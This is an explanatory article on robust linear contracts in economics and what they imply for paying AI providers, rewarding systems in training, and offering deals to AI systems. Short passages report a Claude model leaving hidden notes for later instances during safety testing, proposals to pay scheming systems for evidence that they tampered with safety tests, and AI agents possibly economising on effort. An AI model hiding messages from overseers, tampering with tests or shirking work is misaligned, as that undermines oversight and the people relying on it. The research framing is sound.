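# Linear value-sharing contracts as a model for rewarding AI agents of unknown capability

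## Paying for results when the work is hidden

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party should pay another for work. In its basic model, a principal sets the payment and an agent chooses how to do the work. Often the principal sees only the result, so economists call the agent's choice a hidden action. An agent who finds effort burdensome and gains nothing from it has good reason to cut corners, a problem known as moral hazard. The standard remedy is to make payment depend on the result. In the simplest version, the linear contract, the agent receives a fixed share of the value of the result, as a salesperson on commission does.

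Carroll (2015) proved in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* that when a principal knows only some of the things an agent could do, no contract gives the principal a better worst case than the best linear one. People who train AI systems, or buy work from the firms that run them, also judge largely by results and cannot list everything a system might do. This similarity has drawn economists and computer scientists to contract models of AI. The comparison may still fail for several reasons, first because it is unclear what paying an AI system would mean.

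### The parts of the model

Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort*, a short plain-language account of the theory, uses the example of a consultant. A client hires the consultant to solve a problem and cannot see how hard he tries, only whether he finds a solution and how good it is. More effort makes a good solution more likely. But he might find one by luck without trying, or fail after weeks of work because the problem was hard, so the client cannot infer his effort from the result.

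The formal model describes each action the agent might take only by its cost to the agent, c, and the probability it gives to each level of output, y. The cost may be money or the unpleasantness of effort. Output is what the work is worth to the principal. A contract is a rule w(y) that fixes in advance what the principal pays for each level of output. The payment cannot depend on the action, because the principal never sees it. A linear contract is the rule w(y) = αy, with α between 0 and 1.

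Under limited liability, the payment can never fall below a fixed minimum, here zero, so the client cannot fine the consultant for a bad report or sell him the whole project and leave him with the risk.

The principal first offers a contract, then the agent picks an action, and chance determines the output y. The principal keeps y − w(y), and the agent ends up with w(y) − c. Each party cares only about its expected payoff, the probability-weighted average of these amounts. The agent therefore picks the action that maximizes its own expected payoff and, by assumption, breaks ties in the principal's favor.

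### A principal who knows every action

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example that fits the consultant and is small enough to solve by hand. He can do nothing, at no cost, and hand in a report worth 0. Ordinary effort costs him 1 and produces a report worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. Hard effort costs him 2 and raises the chance of the better report to five in six. If the client pays a flat fee, he does nothing, because he gets the same fee whatever he does.

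The textbook client knows the agent's action set, which is this whole list of actions with their costs and probabilities. The client can then use a method that goes back to Grossman and Hart (1983). For each action, the client finds the cheapest payments that would make the agent choose it, then picks the action that leaves the client with the most. Here the best contract pays 3 for a report worth 7 and nothing for anything less. This is a pass-mark contract, which pays a fixed amount if output reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise. It pays only for the report worth 7 because that result is the best evidence of hard effort. The consultant expects 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 0.5 from hard effort and the same from ordinary effort, and is assumed to break the tie in the client's favour by working hard. The client then expects 6 in output, pays 2.5 on average and keeps 3.5.

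The exact tie keeps the contract cheap but makes it sensitive to small errors. If hard effort really costs the consultant 2.01, he switches to ordinary effort and the client's expected payoff drops to 2.5. Dütting and colleagues count this sensitivity among the drawbacks of optimal contracts, and add that such contracts can be opaque and can even pay less for a better result.

Misjudging one cost is a mild error compared with missing one of the consultant's options. Suppose he also has an old report, written for somebody else, that he can hand over at no cost. It solves the client's problem one time in five and is otherwise worthless. Under the tuned contract, the old report earns him 0.6 on average, more than either kind of real effort, so he hands it over. The client's expected payoff is now 0.8, because the client did the arithmetic correctly but didn't include the old report among the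 consultant's options.

### A principal who knows only some of them

In Carroll's model, the principal knows some of the actions available to the agent, written A₀. The agent knows its full action set, which contains A₀ and possibly other actions. The principal knows that there may be others, but she does not know what they are and assigns no probabilities to them. She judges each contract by its guarantee, meaning her lowest expected payoff across all action sets that contain A₀.

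This criterion uses probabilities for the risks of each action but assumes the worst about which actions are possible. Carroll defends the mixture on the grounds that an action's risks depend on physical events, which may be familiar enough for people to estimate, while the range of actions another person might think of is too abstract to estimate. The criterion is still harsh, because a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one if it is worse. A principal who had good reason to rule out some actions would ignore that information by using this criterion.

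The principal does not know which action the agent took or which actions it could have taken, and both problems arise with AI systems.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why a supervisor may not know what an AI system did. A language model works from a limited window of text that the supervisor may not have seen, its computation can't easily be read from its billions of numerical parameters, and it usually composes its explanation after the fact, without showing the reasoning that led to the decision. The supervisor may itself be an AI system handing subtasks to others, since principal and agent are only roles. Operators can log what a system does, and Rauba and colleagues grant that a principal can obtain these records, but they argue that checking them takes time and money and still leaves gaps.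 An AI system's work is therefore often expensive to inspect rather than strictly hidden, which is a weaker condition than the contract model assumes.

Buyers know less about what an AI system could have done than about what a consultant could have done. Developers train an AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe the result as opaque in both its goals and its conduct. They cite pricing algorithms that ran independently but still arrived at prices above the competitive level, and a Claude model, made by Anthropic, that tried during safety testing to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself. A sensible list of possible actions drawn up beforehand would have included neither. Dütting and colleagues speak of "vast and dynamic action spaces", and their changing matters as much as their size, because a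 new version of a system can do things the old one could not. The buyer or designer does have a record of tests and past jobs, which is the natural counterpart of the known actions because it shows some of what the system can do without limiting what else it might do.

Some purchases of AI work do fit the textbook case. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that picks one of several publicly available language models and decides how much computation to spend. The buyer cannot see what the agent chooses but knows the options and their prices. If the agent has no other choices to make, the buyer can reasonably tailor the payment to those options.

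### Three meanings of "rewarding an AI agent"

In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) assume that AI agents maximise money, and acknowledge that this rests partly on "conflating AI agents with their providers". They think the shortcut is reasonable because providers are mostly profit-seeking firms, whose systems may take on the firm's priorities by design or through training. It works well enough when the firm makes the hidden choice, such as which model to run, but badly when the system does something the firm didn't expect.

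*Reward in training.* In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a procedure scores what the AI system produces and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The designer is the principal and the system under training is the agent. The payment is the score, which the system cannot save or spend and which the designer can raise without spending money. The designer pays for the computation, and the system bears a cost only if the designer writes one into the score, for instance by deducting points for long answers. Output here means the measured quantity used to compute the reward, which can differ from the value the designer had in mind. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty of specifying that reward to the incompleteness of ordinary contracts.

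Paying an AI provider is the arrangement closest to the original model. For example, a law firm hands its due diligence to an AI service and pays the company that runs it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) treats the user as the principal, the provider as the agent, the choice of generative model as the action, and the computing power needed to run that model as the cost. Sreenivas and Larson add the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes and that providers commonly bill for. Their agent receives a share α of the answer's value and pays for the tokens, while the buyer keeps the remaining 1 − α. The payment is money and goes to the provider, so it doesn't matter whether the AI system, which is the provider's equipment, wants anything. Output is the quality of the finished work, as far as the customer can measure it.

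Most customers do not currently buy on these terms. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a market that charges by the token or by subscription. They note that a provider paid by the token gains from wordiness, while one paid a flat subscription gains from giving cheaper, poorer answers. Contract theory recommends charging for the result, which is known commercially as outcome-based pricing. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite guidance from Amazon that suggests charging for AI recruitment per successful candidate screened and per successful hire. Such a price is linear in the number of hires, but it is a share of their value only if the hires are worth about the same.

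Somebody could pay the AI system itself, with money, computing time or some other benefit, in return for its cooperation. This proposal comes from people who worry that an AI system may have aims its developers did not intend. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests compensating such a system for help in making later systems safe. The AI system would be the agent in the full sense, because it would both receive the payment and give something up by cooperating. The output would be something humans can check, such as evidence that the system had tampered with a safety test.

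This arrangement depends on conditions that go without saying for a human consultant. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) states the most basic one: "A contract is only an incentive if the agent's policy can act on it." The system must also believe the offer, and LessWrong's *Dealmaking (AI)* adds that it must expect humans to notice if it fails to comply. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a promise made in one conversation reaches only one running copy of a model, so it is unclear whether the deal binds the other copies, or which of them would count as paid. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that inner experience does not matter, so long as the system acts as if it can make deals. Even by this weaker standard, the system's behaviour has to change with the size and terms of the offer.

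The three arrangements can all involve the same AI system. A customer pays a provider by results, the provider trains its system by rewarding whatever brings in those payments, and a researcher offers the trained system something in return for candour. A theorem that applies to one arrangement need not apply to the others.

### What the different kinds of evidence can settle

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including AI systems nobody has built yet, but it doesn't show whether a given system meets them. The assumptions do provide specific conditions for judging the analogy: whether the agent bears a cost, whether it responds to expected payment, and whether the principal measures what she values.

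To simulate the model with realistic numbers, Sreenivas and Larson measure how the accuracy of several language models rises with the tokens they use on mathematics problems and multi-subject questions, then let simple learning algorithms act as buyer and seller. This can show whether a formula still works with real cost curves, and whether parties who start out uninformed learn to settle on the predicted contract. But the programmers built the simulated seller to pursue its payoff, so the simulation assumes a trait that a language model agent may not have.

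Some experiments test how language models respond to costs and payments. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) holds the payment rule fixed and tests whether models supply effort that is costly to them and mainly benefits a teammate. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tells a model that it holds a balance of credits worth about a dollar each, that upkeep takes 10 credits a round, and that it will shut down for good if the balance drops below zero. The model then chooses between packages of work that pay it and another model different amounts. Such experiments can vary one term of the contract at a time, but the cost and the payment may exist only as sentences in a prompt. Language models have also read a great deal of economics, as Hadfield and Koh point out, so a model that behaves like a textbook agent may be repeating what it has read rather than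 responding to the incentive.

Studies of training runs and markets observe behaviour with real stakes but cannot control its causes. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen offer an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its performance on complex engineering work fell after the company let the model decide how long to think and set the default level of effort to medium. They read this as preliminary evidence that AI agents economise on effort as the theory of moral hazard predicts. However, the changes were also a way to provide faster answers, which many customers want, and the drop in performance alone cannot show whether the motive was to save effort or to respond faster.

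## Why a fixed share gives the best guarantee against unknown actions

The client in the consultant example lost most of her expected payoff because the consultant chose an option she had left off her list. She cannot list every option, but she knows he will switch to an unlisted one only if he expects to gain at least as much from it as from those on the list. Carroll's theorem relies on this fact. If the agent's gains always come with gains for the principal, then a lower limit on what the agent earns also sets a lower limit on what the principal earns.

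### From the agent's payoff to the principal's

In Carroll's short account of the theory, the principal knows of one action that yields an expected output of 90 and costs the agent 10. She offers the agent a third of the output. The known action would earn the agent 30 − 10 = 20 after its cost, so any other action it chooses must also earn it at least 20 after costs. Her expected payment is therefore at least 20. She keeps two dollars for every dollar she pays, so she can expect at least 40, whatever other actions the agent can take.

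The general argument takes three steps. Write E[y] for the expected output of an action, and U for the agent's assured payoff, the most it can expect from the known actions under the contract on offer. The full action set contains the known actions, so whatever the agent chooses brings it at least U after costs. Costs are never negative, so the expected payment must also be at least U. And under a linear contract the principal keeps (1−α)/α for every unit she pays out. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

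((1−α)/α) × U.

This argument holds however many unknown actions there are and whatever they involve, but it requires U to be positive. Carroll therefore assumes that at least one known action is worth more than it costs, which makes U positive when the agent's share is close enough to 1.

The principal cannot count on more than this bound. In the example with the one-third share, suppose the agent finds an action that costs it nothing and produces slightly more than 60. It earns slightly more than 20, so it switches, and the principal keeps slightly more than 40. The worst unknown action is therefore one that costs the agent nothing and produces mediocre results. Destroying the output would reduce the agent's own pay, and the basic model gives it no reason to accept that loss.

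### How the agent weighs output against cost

A small piece of algebra explains why a share works against actions that nobody has thought of. Under a linear contract the agent receives αy and bears the cost c, and

αy − c = α(y − c/α).

The agent maximizes αE[y] − c, and dividing by α does not change which action is best, so it chooses the action with the highest E[y] − c/α. This is the principal's expected output before she pays the agent, minus 1/α times the agent's cost. A dollar of cost therefore weighs as much as two dollars of output when the agent's share is one half, and as much as ten when it is one tenth. When α is 1, the agent counts its cost only once and, as Dütting and colleagues note, picks the action that creates the most total value, but the principal keeps none of it.

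The identity holds for every possible action, including those the principal has never imagined. Under a pass mark, the agent gains nothing from output just short of the threshold or from extra output beyond it. Its interests match the principal's only for the actions she had in mind when she set the threshold.

The factor 1/α is also the weakness of a share. An agent with a one-third share will refuse to spend 10 to add 25 to output, although doing so would make the two parties together 15 better off. For the same reason, free unknown actions are the most harmful. The agent will switch from Carroll's known action only if the new action yields at least 60 plus three times its cost. A new action that costs 5 would have to produce 75, which leaves the principal better off than a free action that produces 60. If none of the agent's actions cost it anything, any positive share leads it to maximize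 expected output.

### The best share

A larger share raises the agent's assured payoff, so an unknown action has to produce more before the agent will switch to it. It also leaves the principal with less of whatever the agent produces. The best share balances these effects. For a single known action, U = αE[y] − c, and multiplying out the bound gives

E[y] + c − (αE[y] + c/α).

Only the bracket depends on the share. Its two terms always multiply to cE[y], and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting αE[y] = c/α gives the best share,

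α = √(c/E[y]).

The bracket then equals 2√(cE[y]), so the guarantee is

E[y] + c − 2√(cE[y]) = (√E[y] − √c)².

A principal who knows several actions calculates √E[y] − √c for each, picks the action with the highest value, and sets the share based on that action. She does not need to know the probabilities behind the averages.

As an illustration, suppose the one known action costs the agent 25 and yields either 200 or 0 with equal chances. Expected output is 100, so the best share is √(25/100) = 1/2 and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25. Other shares give these results:

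| Share α | Agent's payoff from the known action | Principal's payoff if the agent takes it | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 70 | 11.7 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 25 | 16.7 |

A share of 0.25 just covers the agent's cost. It would be the best share if the principal were sure that the agent had no other way to earn money. But it guarantees her nothing, because it leaves the agent no surplus, and the agent would switch to any action that takes no effort and produces even a little output. The robust share is the square root of this minimum share, which is always larger than the minimum because the minimum is below 1. If effort costs 1 percent of expected output, the robust share is 10 percent.

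The guarantee changes slowly near its peak, so a principal who slightly misjudges the agent's cost loses little. Setting the share too high is safer than setting it too low, since the guarantee is still 19.3 at a share of 0.7 but only 11.7 at 0.3.

The principal's guarantee depends on how costly the known action is. With α at its best value, the guarantee can also be written as (1−α)²E[y], which is 81 percent of expected output when effort costs 1 percent of it, 25 percent when effort costs a quarter, and less than 9 percent when effort costs half. If the known action costs nothing, the formula gives a share of zero and guarantees all of E[y], but only because the model assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. A very small positive share gives the agent a reason to act and costs the principal almost nothing.

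### A share compared with a pass mark

Suppose the principal in the illustration instead offers a pass-mark contract, which pays 60 whenever output reaches 50. The known action reaches that mark half the time, so the agent expects 30 in pay, or 5 after costs. The principal keeps 70 on average, compared with 50 under the half share.

Suppose the agent discovers a way to produce 50 for certain at no cost. Under the pass mark, it collects 60 every time, so the principal receives 50, pays 60 and loses 10. Under the half share, the free action earns the agent 25, the same as it expects from the known action. If the agent takes the free action, the principal still gets 25.

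The agent is indifferent here, so under the model's tie-breaking rule it stays with the known action and the principal gets 50. Carroll interprets the rule as shorthand for a contract that comes with a recommended action, which an indifferent agent has no reason to ignore. But if the free action produced even slightly more than 50, the agent would take it and the principal would keep slightly more than 25, so her payoff can be arbitrarily close to 25 but not below it.

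This protection costs the principal less than the gap between 70 and 50 suggests. If the agent takes the known action, a share of 0.3 pays it 30 on average and leaves the principal 70, the same as under the pass mark. But the 0.3 share guarantees her 11.7, while the pass mark could leave her with a loss of 10. In this job, the pass mark has no advantage over a linear contract with the same average pay.

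When there are several known actions, a linear contract can leave the client with less than a tuned contract would. Dütting and colleagues calculate that if the client's list of the consultant's actions is complete, the best linear contract leaves her 3, against 3.5 under the tuned contract. Carroll's formula gives a share of √(2/6), about 0.58, and a guarantee of about 1.07. At that share the consultant works hard even with the old report in his drawer, and the client keeps about 2.5, against 0.8 under the tuned contract. Compared with the tuned contract, she loses about 1 if her list was complete and gains about 1.7 if it omitted the old report.

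### Why no other contract does better

A pass mark of 50 with a prize of 60 is easy to fault, since the prize exceeds the output that earns it. Suppose the principal raises the pass mark to 100 and leaves the prize at 60. She can no longer lose money, and the known action still gives the agent 5. But suppose the agent also has a free action that produces 100 slightly more than one time in twelve and otherwise nothing. This action earns the agent slightly more than 60/12 = 5, so the agent would switch to it, and the principal would keep only about 40/12, or 3.3. Carroll's proof converts this contract, or any other with a positive guarantee, into a linear contract that guarantees at least as much.

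The contract can be drawn as a curve on a graph with output on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical. With the pass mark at 100, the curve stays at zero until output reaches 100, then jumps to 60. Each action is a point whose coordinates are its expected output and expected payment. Since both are averages over points on the curve, the action's point must lie in the curve's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the curve. The principal's payoff is the horizontal coordinate minus the vertical one, so she does worse as the point moves left or up.

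The agent will not accept an expected payment below U. The worst-case point, Q, is the point at or above that height where the principal's payoff is lowest. If Q were higher than U, adding a small chance of zero output, from which the principal earns nothing or less, would lower her payoff while keeping the agent at or above U. Q would then not be the worst point, so it must lie at height U, on the left edge of the region. In the illustration, its coordinates are 8.3 and 5.

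In the model, the agent may have an action that reaches Q or comes arbitrarily close to it. This action has zero cost and produces Q's mixture of outputs, plus a tiny chance of the best-paid output so that the agent strictly prefers the action. If the principal could rule out enough actions, the worst remaining point might lie inside the region, and the next step would fail.

*The supporting line.* Because Q sits on the edge of a region without dents, some straight line touches the region at Q and leaves all of it on one side. Carroll writes this as an inequality that holds at every level of output:

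y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y), with λ greater than zero.

The left side is what the principal keeps, so the inequality means she keeps at least κ plus λ times the payment. The same holds on average, and the expected payment is at least U, so she can expect at least κ + λU. At Q she gets exactly that, so κ + λU is the contract's guarantee. In the illustration, the line runs from the origin through the point where output is 100 and payment is 60. This gives κ = 0 and λ = 2/3, so the guarantee is 2/3 × 5, or about 3.3, as found above. Even a nonlinear contract therefore gets its guarantee from a linear relation between the two parties' payoffs.

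*Using the line as the contract.* Now let the principal pay according to the line itself:

w′(y) = (y − κ)/(1 + λ).

This is an affine contract, meaning a share of output plus a constant. The line is never below the old curve, so w′ pays at least as much as the old contract at every output, and the agent's assured payoff under it, U′, is at least U. The inequality is now an equality, so the principal gets exactly κ plus λ times the payment. Her guarantee is therefore at least κ + λU′, which is no lower than the old guarantee of κ + λU.

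In the illustration, w′ pays 60 percent of output. The agent's assured payoff rises from 5 to 35, and the principal's guarantee rises from 3.3 to 23.3. Paying more at every level of output protects the principal because the agent now gives up more by leaving the known action, so an unknown action must produce more before the agent will switch. However, if the agent takes the known action, the principal keeps 40 instead of 70.

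If the line starts above zero, w′ includes a fixed fee that the agent receives whatever it does. The fee doesn't affect which action the agent chooses, so the principal can remove it, leaving a linear contract and saving that amount in every case. Limited liability ensures that the constant is never a charge to the agent, so removing it never makes the principal worse off.

To finish the proof, Carroll shows that a best linear contract exists, because the guarantee varies continuously as the share goes from 0 to 1 and so reaches a maximum. If a nonlinear contract had a guarantee above that maximum, the steps above would turn it into a linear contract that also exceeded the maximum, which is impossible. The theorem compares only contracts that the principal fixes in advance, without choosing among them at random. In the illustration, the principal can raise the guarantee from 23.3 to 25 by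 lowering the share from 0.6 to 0.5.

Carroll also gives a shorter proof, which he credits to Lucas Maestri. It uses the average share of output that a contract pays the agent under the known action the agent would choose. For the pass mark at 100, this share is 30/100. A linear contract with the same share gives both parties the same payoffs from that action, and it guarantees the principal 11.7, compared with 3.3 under the pass mark. The linear contract never guarantees less than the original. Suppose, for example, that under the linear contract the agent switches to an action with only 40 percent of the known action's expected output. Another possible unknown action has the same cost as that one, but copies the known action's results 40 percent of the time and otherwise yields nothing. Under the original contract, this action would tempt the agent at least as strongly and leave the principal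 no better off than the linear contract does. Carroll prefers the supporting-line proof because it extends to contracts based on several measures and shows more directly when only linear contracts are best.

### When linear contracts are the only best ones

By the theorem, a linear contract is among the best, but others may tie with it. In the illustration, suppose 200 is the highest possible output. A prize of 100 for an output of 200, with nothing for anything less, then guarantees the principal 25, the same as the half share. The known action earns the agent 25 after costs under both contracts. Under the prize, the agent would switch to a free alternative only if it reached 200 at least one time in four, and the principal keeps 100 each time it does. The contracts tie because the known action only ever yields 0 or 200, and both pay the same at those outputs.

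Carroll rules out such ties with a condition called full support, which requires every known action, apart from doing nothing at no cost, to give each possible level of output some chance. Every contract with the best guarantee is then linear. If a contract falls below its supporting line at any output, the known action will sometimes produce that output, so switching to the line strictly raises the agent's assured payoff and, with it, the principal's guarantee.

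Suppose the illustration changes so that the possible outputs are 0, 100 and 200, and the known action produces them with chances of 45, 10 and 45 percent. Expected output is still 100, so the half share still guarantees 25. The prize of 100 for an output of 200 now guarantees only 20, and changing the size of the prize raises that guarantee by only about 0.1 at best.

When a job can only succeed or fail, and failure is worth nothing, a pass mark and a linear contract are the same thing, because a success fee is a fixed share of the value of success.

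### Earlier arguments for linear contracts

Economists had a practical reason to look for a result like this, because commissions, royalties and crop shares are common but textbook models tend to recommend more complicated payments.

Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, studied a landlord who must set a worker's reward without knowing how burdensome the worker finds the work. In the basic version, which Hurwicz and Shapiro (1977) set out in a discussion paper of the same title, the worker's burden from producing y is ay², and the landlord does not know a. A worker who keeps a share k of the output produces k/(2a), which leaves the landlord k(1−k)/(2a). This is highest at k = 1/2 for every a, so among linear rewards the landlord should offer half the output, even without knowing a.

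The harder question was whether a nonlinear reward could do better. Comparing worst-case payoffs doesn't help, because a might be so large that every reward brings the landlord almost nothing. Hurwicz and Shapiro therefore looked for the reward with the highest worst-case ratio between the landlord's gain and what a fully informed landlord could have earned from the same worker. Only the equal split achieves the highest ratio, even when rewards with kinks and jumps are allowed, and it guarantees half of the informed landlord's gain. But the result depends heavily on the form of the cost. Also, if the landlord knows an upper or lower limit on a, some other reward does at least as well with every possible worker and better with some. Carroll needs no formula for cost, and he can use the worst-case payoff itself because his principal knows at least one worthwhile action. The half share in the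 illustration above comes from setting the cost at a quarter of expected output.

In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), Holmström and Milgrom model an agent who influences a randomly fluctuating output over time. The principal may base pay on the output's entire path, but the best contract depends only on the endpoint and is linear in it. They thought linear rules were popular because they are robust, but suspected that no traditional model with probabilities over the unknowns could show this well. Carroll argues that the linearity in their own model comes from the incentive problem being the same at every moment, regardless of what has happened so far, rather than from robustness. The problem stays the same because the agent's attitude to risk does not change with its wealth.

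The reasoning in Diamond (1998), *Managerial Incentives*, is the closest to Carroll's. A manager decides how hard to work and which projects or gambles to take on, and a payment that rewards effort cheaply may distort the choice of projects. The working-paper version, Diamond (1995), showed that the best contract approaches a linear one as the cost of effort becomes small compared with what is at stake, as when a manager earns millions and the firm's profits are in the billions. This holds only if the manager can vary the chances of the different results freely enough.

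Diamond also considered a manager who can take any fair gamble and buy any fair insurance policy. In an ordinary model, a bonus for one high result is a cheap way to motivate effort, because that result is good evidence of effort. Gambling weakens this evidence. A manager who has not worked can stake a low expected profit on reaching the bonus, and the ratio of his chance of winning it to that of a manager who has worked equals the ratio of their expected profits. The bonus then costs the firm as much as a proportional payment would, and many contracts tie for best. Diamond assumes that the manager has all these gambles, whereas Carroll assumes only that the principal cannot rule them out. Under full support, her uncertainty is enough to make linear contracts the only optimal ones.

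Chassang, in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (2013), derived the same lower bound for a linear contract by the same calculation. He also proved that linear contracts are optimal in a particular class of environments when judged by the worst-case ratio of the principal's profit to the largest total surplus available. Carroll says he added the argument that any nonlinear contract can be improved by replacing it with a linear one, and that he allowed any set of known actions.

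Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen later proved a similar result for a principal who knows more. According to Dütting and colleagues, she knows every action, its cost and its expected output, but not how likely each level of output is. A linear contract again gives the best guarantee. Uncertainty about either the actions available to the agent or the distribution of output from known actions can therefore lead to linear contracts.

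Carroll thinks people who cannot write down their whole problem may settle for a commission because it does reasonably well across a range of rough models of that problem, rather than because they have calculated a worst case. The argument above does not prove that people make that calculation.

### When the principal knows the action set

Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify restricting the principal to linear contracts when she knows everything the agent can do, as many economic models do to keep the mathematics manageable. In that case, the best contract is generally not linear, and even the best linear contract usually has a different share from the one that gives the best guarantee against unknown actions.

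In the illustration, a principal who was certain that the agent could only take the known action or do nothing would offer a share of 0.25 and keep 75. The robust share is twice as large. If the agent's cost doubled, the principal who was certain would double the share, while the robust share would rise by only about 41 percent.

Two contracts can also leave the client with the same amount if she knows all the consultant's options, but protect her very differently if she doesn't. If her original list of his options is complete, she keeps 3 whether his share is 1/4 or 1/2, because he makes an ordinary effort for the smaller share and works hard for the larger one. If he may have options that aren't on the list, the 1/4 share guarantees her 0 and the 1/2 share guarantees her 1.

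The buyer in Sreenivas and Larson's model knows all the agent's options, so she cannot use Carroll's theorem to justify paying a share. She may still want to pay one because it is simple.

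## How the result changes with its assumptions

In the earlier example, the job has one known action, which costs the agent 25 and yields 200 or 0 with equal chances. The best share is one half, which guarantees the principal 25. The known action is worth 75 on average after its cost, so she secures only a third of what she knows the agent could create. Part of the shortfall comes from assumptions other than her ignorance of the action set, and changing one of them can alter the size of the share, the form of the payment, or both.

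### Charging the agent a fee

Without limited liability, the principal could guarantee herself the full 75. She would sell the agent the entire output for a fixed fee of 75 (the contract w(y) = y − 75). The agent would accept because the known action lets it break even on average. She would then receive 75 whatever the agent did. Carroll points out that no contract could guarantee her more, since the agent may have nothing better than the known action and will not work at an expected loss.

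The sale moves all the risk to the agent. Half the time the known action yields nothing, and the agent loses 100, counting the fee and its own cost. The principal also gives up any share of the extra gain if the agent proves more capable than expected. If the agent turns out to have a free action that produces 180, she still gets 75, while the half share would have brought her 90.

An agent with some money can pay a smaller fee in return for a share of the value. With a fee of 25 and a share of 0.5, the agent still breaks even on the known action, and the principal's guarantee doubles to 50. With a fee of 50, the share must rise to 0.75 for the agent to break even, and the guarantee increases to 66.7. A firm that sells AI work may be able to afford such a fee, but an AI system that owns nothing cannot.

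The opposite problem arises when the agent has a better offer elsewhere. Suppose it could earn 35 in another job, after costs. The principal could keep the agent's share at 0.5 and add a salary of 10, which would cut her guarantee to 15. Raising the share to 0.6 instead would cut it only to 23.3. Carroll proves that raising the share is never worse than adding a salary, because a larger share also brings the agent's choices closer to the ones she wants.

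### Knowing more about the unknown actions

Under the half share, the worst case is a free action that produces 50. The principal may doubt that anyone could produce that much at no cost. Suppose she knows that each unit of expected output costs the agent at least 0.1. The best contract is still linear, but the share falls to about 0.47 and the guarantee rises to 31.5. Carroll proves that a linear contract remains best for any convex lower limit on cost, meaning that each further unit of expected output adds at least as much to the minimum cost as the unit before.

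The lowest possible cost may also depend on other things that the principal can observe, such as the computation an AI service used. The best contract then pays a separate rate for each of these quantities, plus a constant. With observables z₁ to zₖ, the first of which is output, it has the form

w = α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ + β.

This form can produce a curved contract even when the principal observes only output. She may know that reliable results cost the agent a lot, while a gamble with the same average output could cost little. In Carroll's example, the lower limit on cost falls as the variance of output y rises. Variance depends on the averages of y and y², so y² serves as a second observable and the best contract is quadratic in output.

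The argument for a linear contract requires a wide range of possible unknown actions. Carroll shows that nothing changes if the principal thinks the agent has at most one action she doesn't know about, provided it could be any action. The argument fails if the unknown actions must all be close to the known ones. Suppose every unlisted option of the consultant nearly duplicates a listed one. The client can then pay slightly more than the tuned prize, say 3.1 for a report worth 7. The consultant now gains slightly more from hard effort than from ordinary effort, and so chooses hard effort or something very like it. The client keeps about 3.4, while no linear contract can guarantee her more than 3.

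In *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, Antic finds that an efficient contract may be a plain share, a debt contract, or a mixture of the two, depending on the gap between the worst action set the parties consider possible and their baseline set. Under a debt contract, the funder collects everything up to a fixed amount and the other party keeps the rest.

All these results assume that both parties care only about average amounts of money. If they dislike risk, and the principal knows how much each of them values each amount, Carroll says a variation of his proof shows that the contract is affine in utility, the value a party places on money, instead of in money itself. For example, suppose the agent values a payment at its square root and the principal cares only about the average. Under one such contract, she keeps ten times the square root of what she pays. She pays 25 out of an output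 of 75 and 100 out of an output of 200, so the agent's share rises from a third to a half.

### Drawing the share at random

The agent knows which actions it can take, and Carroll shows that the principal could raise her guarantee if she also knew them before choosing a contract. Offering a menu of contracts to draw out this information doesn't help. Suppose an agent with only the known actions would pick a certain contract from the menu, and that this contract, offered alone, would go badly for the principal if the agent had some extra action. An agent with that extra action would switch to another contract on the menu only for higher pay, which would leave the principal with even less.

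Kambhampati (2023) proved that a principal can raise her guarantee by choosing at random between two shares. She sets the odds in advance, and the agent sees which share was drawn before it acts. In the illustration, she might offer a share of 0.25 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. The table gives her expected payoff against two extra actions, the most damaging one for each share. Both actions are free to the agent.

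| Contract | Extra action produces just over 50 | Extra action produces almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 0.25 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Share of 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| Lottery over both | 30 | 30 |

An agent with a quarter share earns no surplus from the known action, so it would switch to an action that produces almost nothing, while an agent with a half share would not. Either agent would switch to an action that produces 50, but under the quarter share the principal keeps three quarters of that output. No single action set gives the principal the worst outcome under both shares, and a lottery between the two shares guarantees the principal 30.

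Using more shares raises the guarantee further. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, and a team working independently found the best lottery, and the two teams then combined their work as Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. Write U(α) for the agent's assured payoff at share α. The highest share in the lottery, α*, is the one that maximizes

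U(α) / (−ln(1−α)),

and the maximum is the principal's guarantee. She draws the share from the range between 0 and α*, and the probability that it is no higher than α is ln(1−α)/ln(1−α*).

In the illustration, U(α) = 100α − 25. This gives α* ≈ 0.618 and a guarantee of about 38.2, compared with 25 for the best fixed share. The average share is about 0.36. Roughly 28 percent of draws exceed one half, and 30 percent fall below 0.25, which is too low to cover the agent's cost of taking the known action.

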